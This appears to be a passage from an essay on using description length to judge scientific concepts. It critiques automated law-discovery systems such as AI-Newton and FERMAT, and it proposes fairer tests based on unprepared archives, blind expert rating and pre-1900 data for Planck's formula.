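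The best hand-written score favours concepts that take few steps to build, so it is close to description length. It is purpose-free, and it found roughly twice as many items as random choice, which supports the idea that short constructions are a useful guide, at least at the start. But concepts in an introductory textbook tend to be simple, so the score might do worse on a list from advanced mathematics.

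The learned scores are weaker evidence for a purpose-free definition because, like the weights in Gangloff's profile of theorems, they depend on people's choices. Tsoukalas and colleagues also measured success with the same lists that had guided the learning, so their results do not show that a learned score would work in a field where nobody had supplied a list.

### What people chose in advance

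The main objection to this evidence is that people made the important choices before the search began. Fang and colleagues generated AI-Newton's data by solving the equations of Newtonian mechanics, so they knew that a short theory of the data existed. They chose positions and lengths as the system's inputs and let it calculate rates of change. Physicists took a long time to learn that these were the right things to measure. Fang and colleagues also supplied experiments that isolate one effect at a time, such as a ball hanging from a spring.

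AI-Newton still found the important laws after the researchers removed some experiments at random, so it did not depend on any one crucial experiment. But people who knew mechanics had designed all of the experiments.

One can reply that the search had no human goal. This is true of the AI Physicist and the exhaustive search for formulas, which both minimised bits and received no reward for matching a known law. The cosmology results support the reply, because a criterion with a hidden bias towards accepted theories would not have ranked the Friedmann equation below more than 30 others. The reply doesn't work for FERMAT's learned scores, which were rewarded for matching a human list.

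I think the reply is enough to defend the limited claim that the shortest accurate description of well-chosen, fairly clean data is often a law that people value. It does not show that someone could have used description length to choose the data.

It is easier for a program to produce a valuable law than to identify it among its other results. AI-Newton produced about 50 general laws, and Fang and colleagues chose which ones to present as significant. If a program lists a famous law among many unwanted results, its users still have to pick it out.

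### A fairer test

A fairer test would start with data not prepared for the purpose. Researchers could give a program a large archive of measurements, including many irrelevant variables, and let it decide which to study. They would have to fix its scoring rule and its set of operations beforehand. They could then repeat the search with other reasonable sets of operations, since a result that ranks first with only one set may do so because of that set.

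Experts should also judge the results the program ranks highly, whether or not they match known laws. They could rate a mix of high-scoring and low-scoring results without knowing the scores. This would show how many worthless results score well, which a count of rediscovered laws can't show. If the score is learned, researchers could train it on number theory and test it on a list from another field that someone else compiled.

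Language models complicate such tests because their training data includes textbooks that state the known laws. Invented worlds with unfamiliar laws would avoid this problem, but there is no record of which of those laws people would come to value. Old data could solve both problems if the program used no language model, or one trained only on text from before the discovery. For example, researchers could collect physical measurements made before 1900, when Max Planck found his formula for the light that hot objects emit. Desmond cites this formula as a rare case of a scientific law that came partly from fitting a curve to data. Researchers could then test whether a program with no information from later physics ranked Planck's formula near the top of everything it found in the measurements.
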